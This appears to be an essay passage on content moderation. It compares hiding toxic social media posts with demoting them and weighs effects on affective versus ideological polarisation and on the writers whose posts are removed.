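Hiding hostile posts can remove much more of a discussion than demoting them does. On a day when almost every post about an election is angry, a feed that demotes toxic posts will still show the least angry ones near the top. A filter that hides every post above a fixed toxicity score could remove most of the discussion, including news that people would have wanted to know.

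Hiding a comment can also remove civil text. In the mental health experiment, hiding a Reddit comment hid all the replies beneath it, even a polite rebuttal from the other side. That would remove opposing views, which is what critics of filters worry about. A demoted comment can keep its replies, so people who find it can still read them.

Even if deletion and demotion affect people's warmth in the same way, they could affect people's opinions differently. None of these experiments reported whether people's positions on issues moved further apart. Someone who no longer sees Republicans insulting people might feel warmer towards them but also hear fewer of their arguments about taxes. Filtering could then lower affective polarisation while leaving ideological polarisation unchanged, or even increasing it.

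The biggest difference may be the effect on the people who write the posts. The extensions hid or moved posts for one reader at a time, and the writers never found out. But Facebook users wrote less for a while after the platform deleted one of their comments, and Reddit users wrote less about politics in a forum after its moderators removed one of theirs. Writers who think the moderators are biased may also become angrier at the other side, even as their readers become calmer. An experiment that changes only what readers see can't detect this. A trial would also have to survey the people whose posts were deleted.
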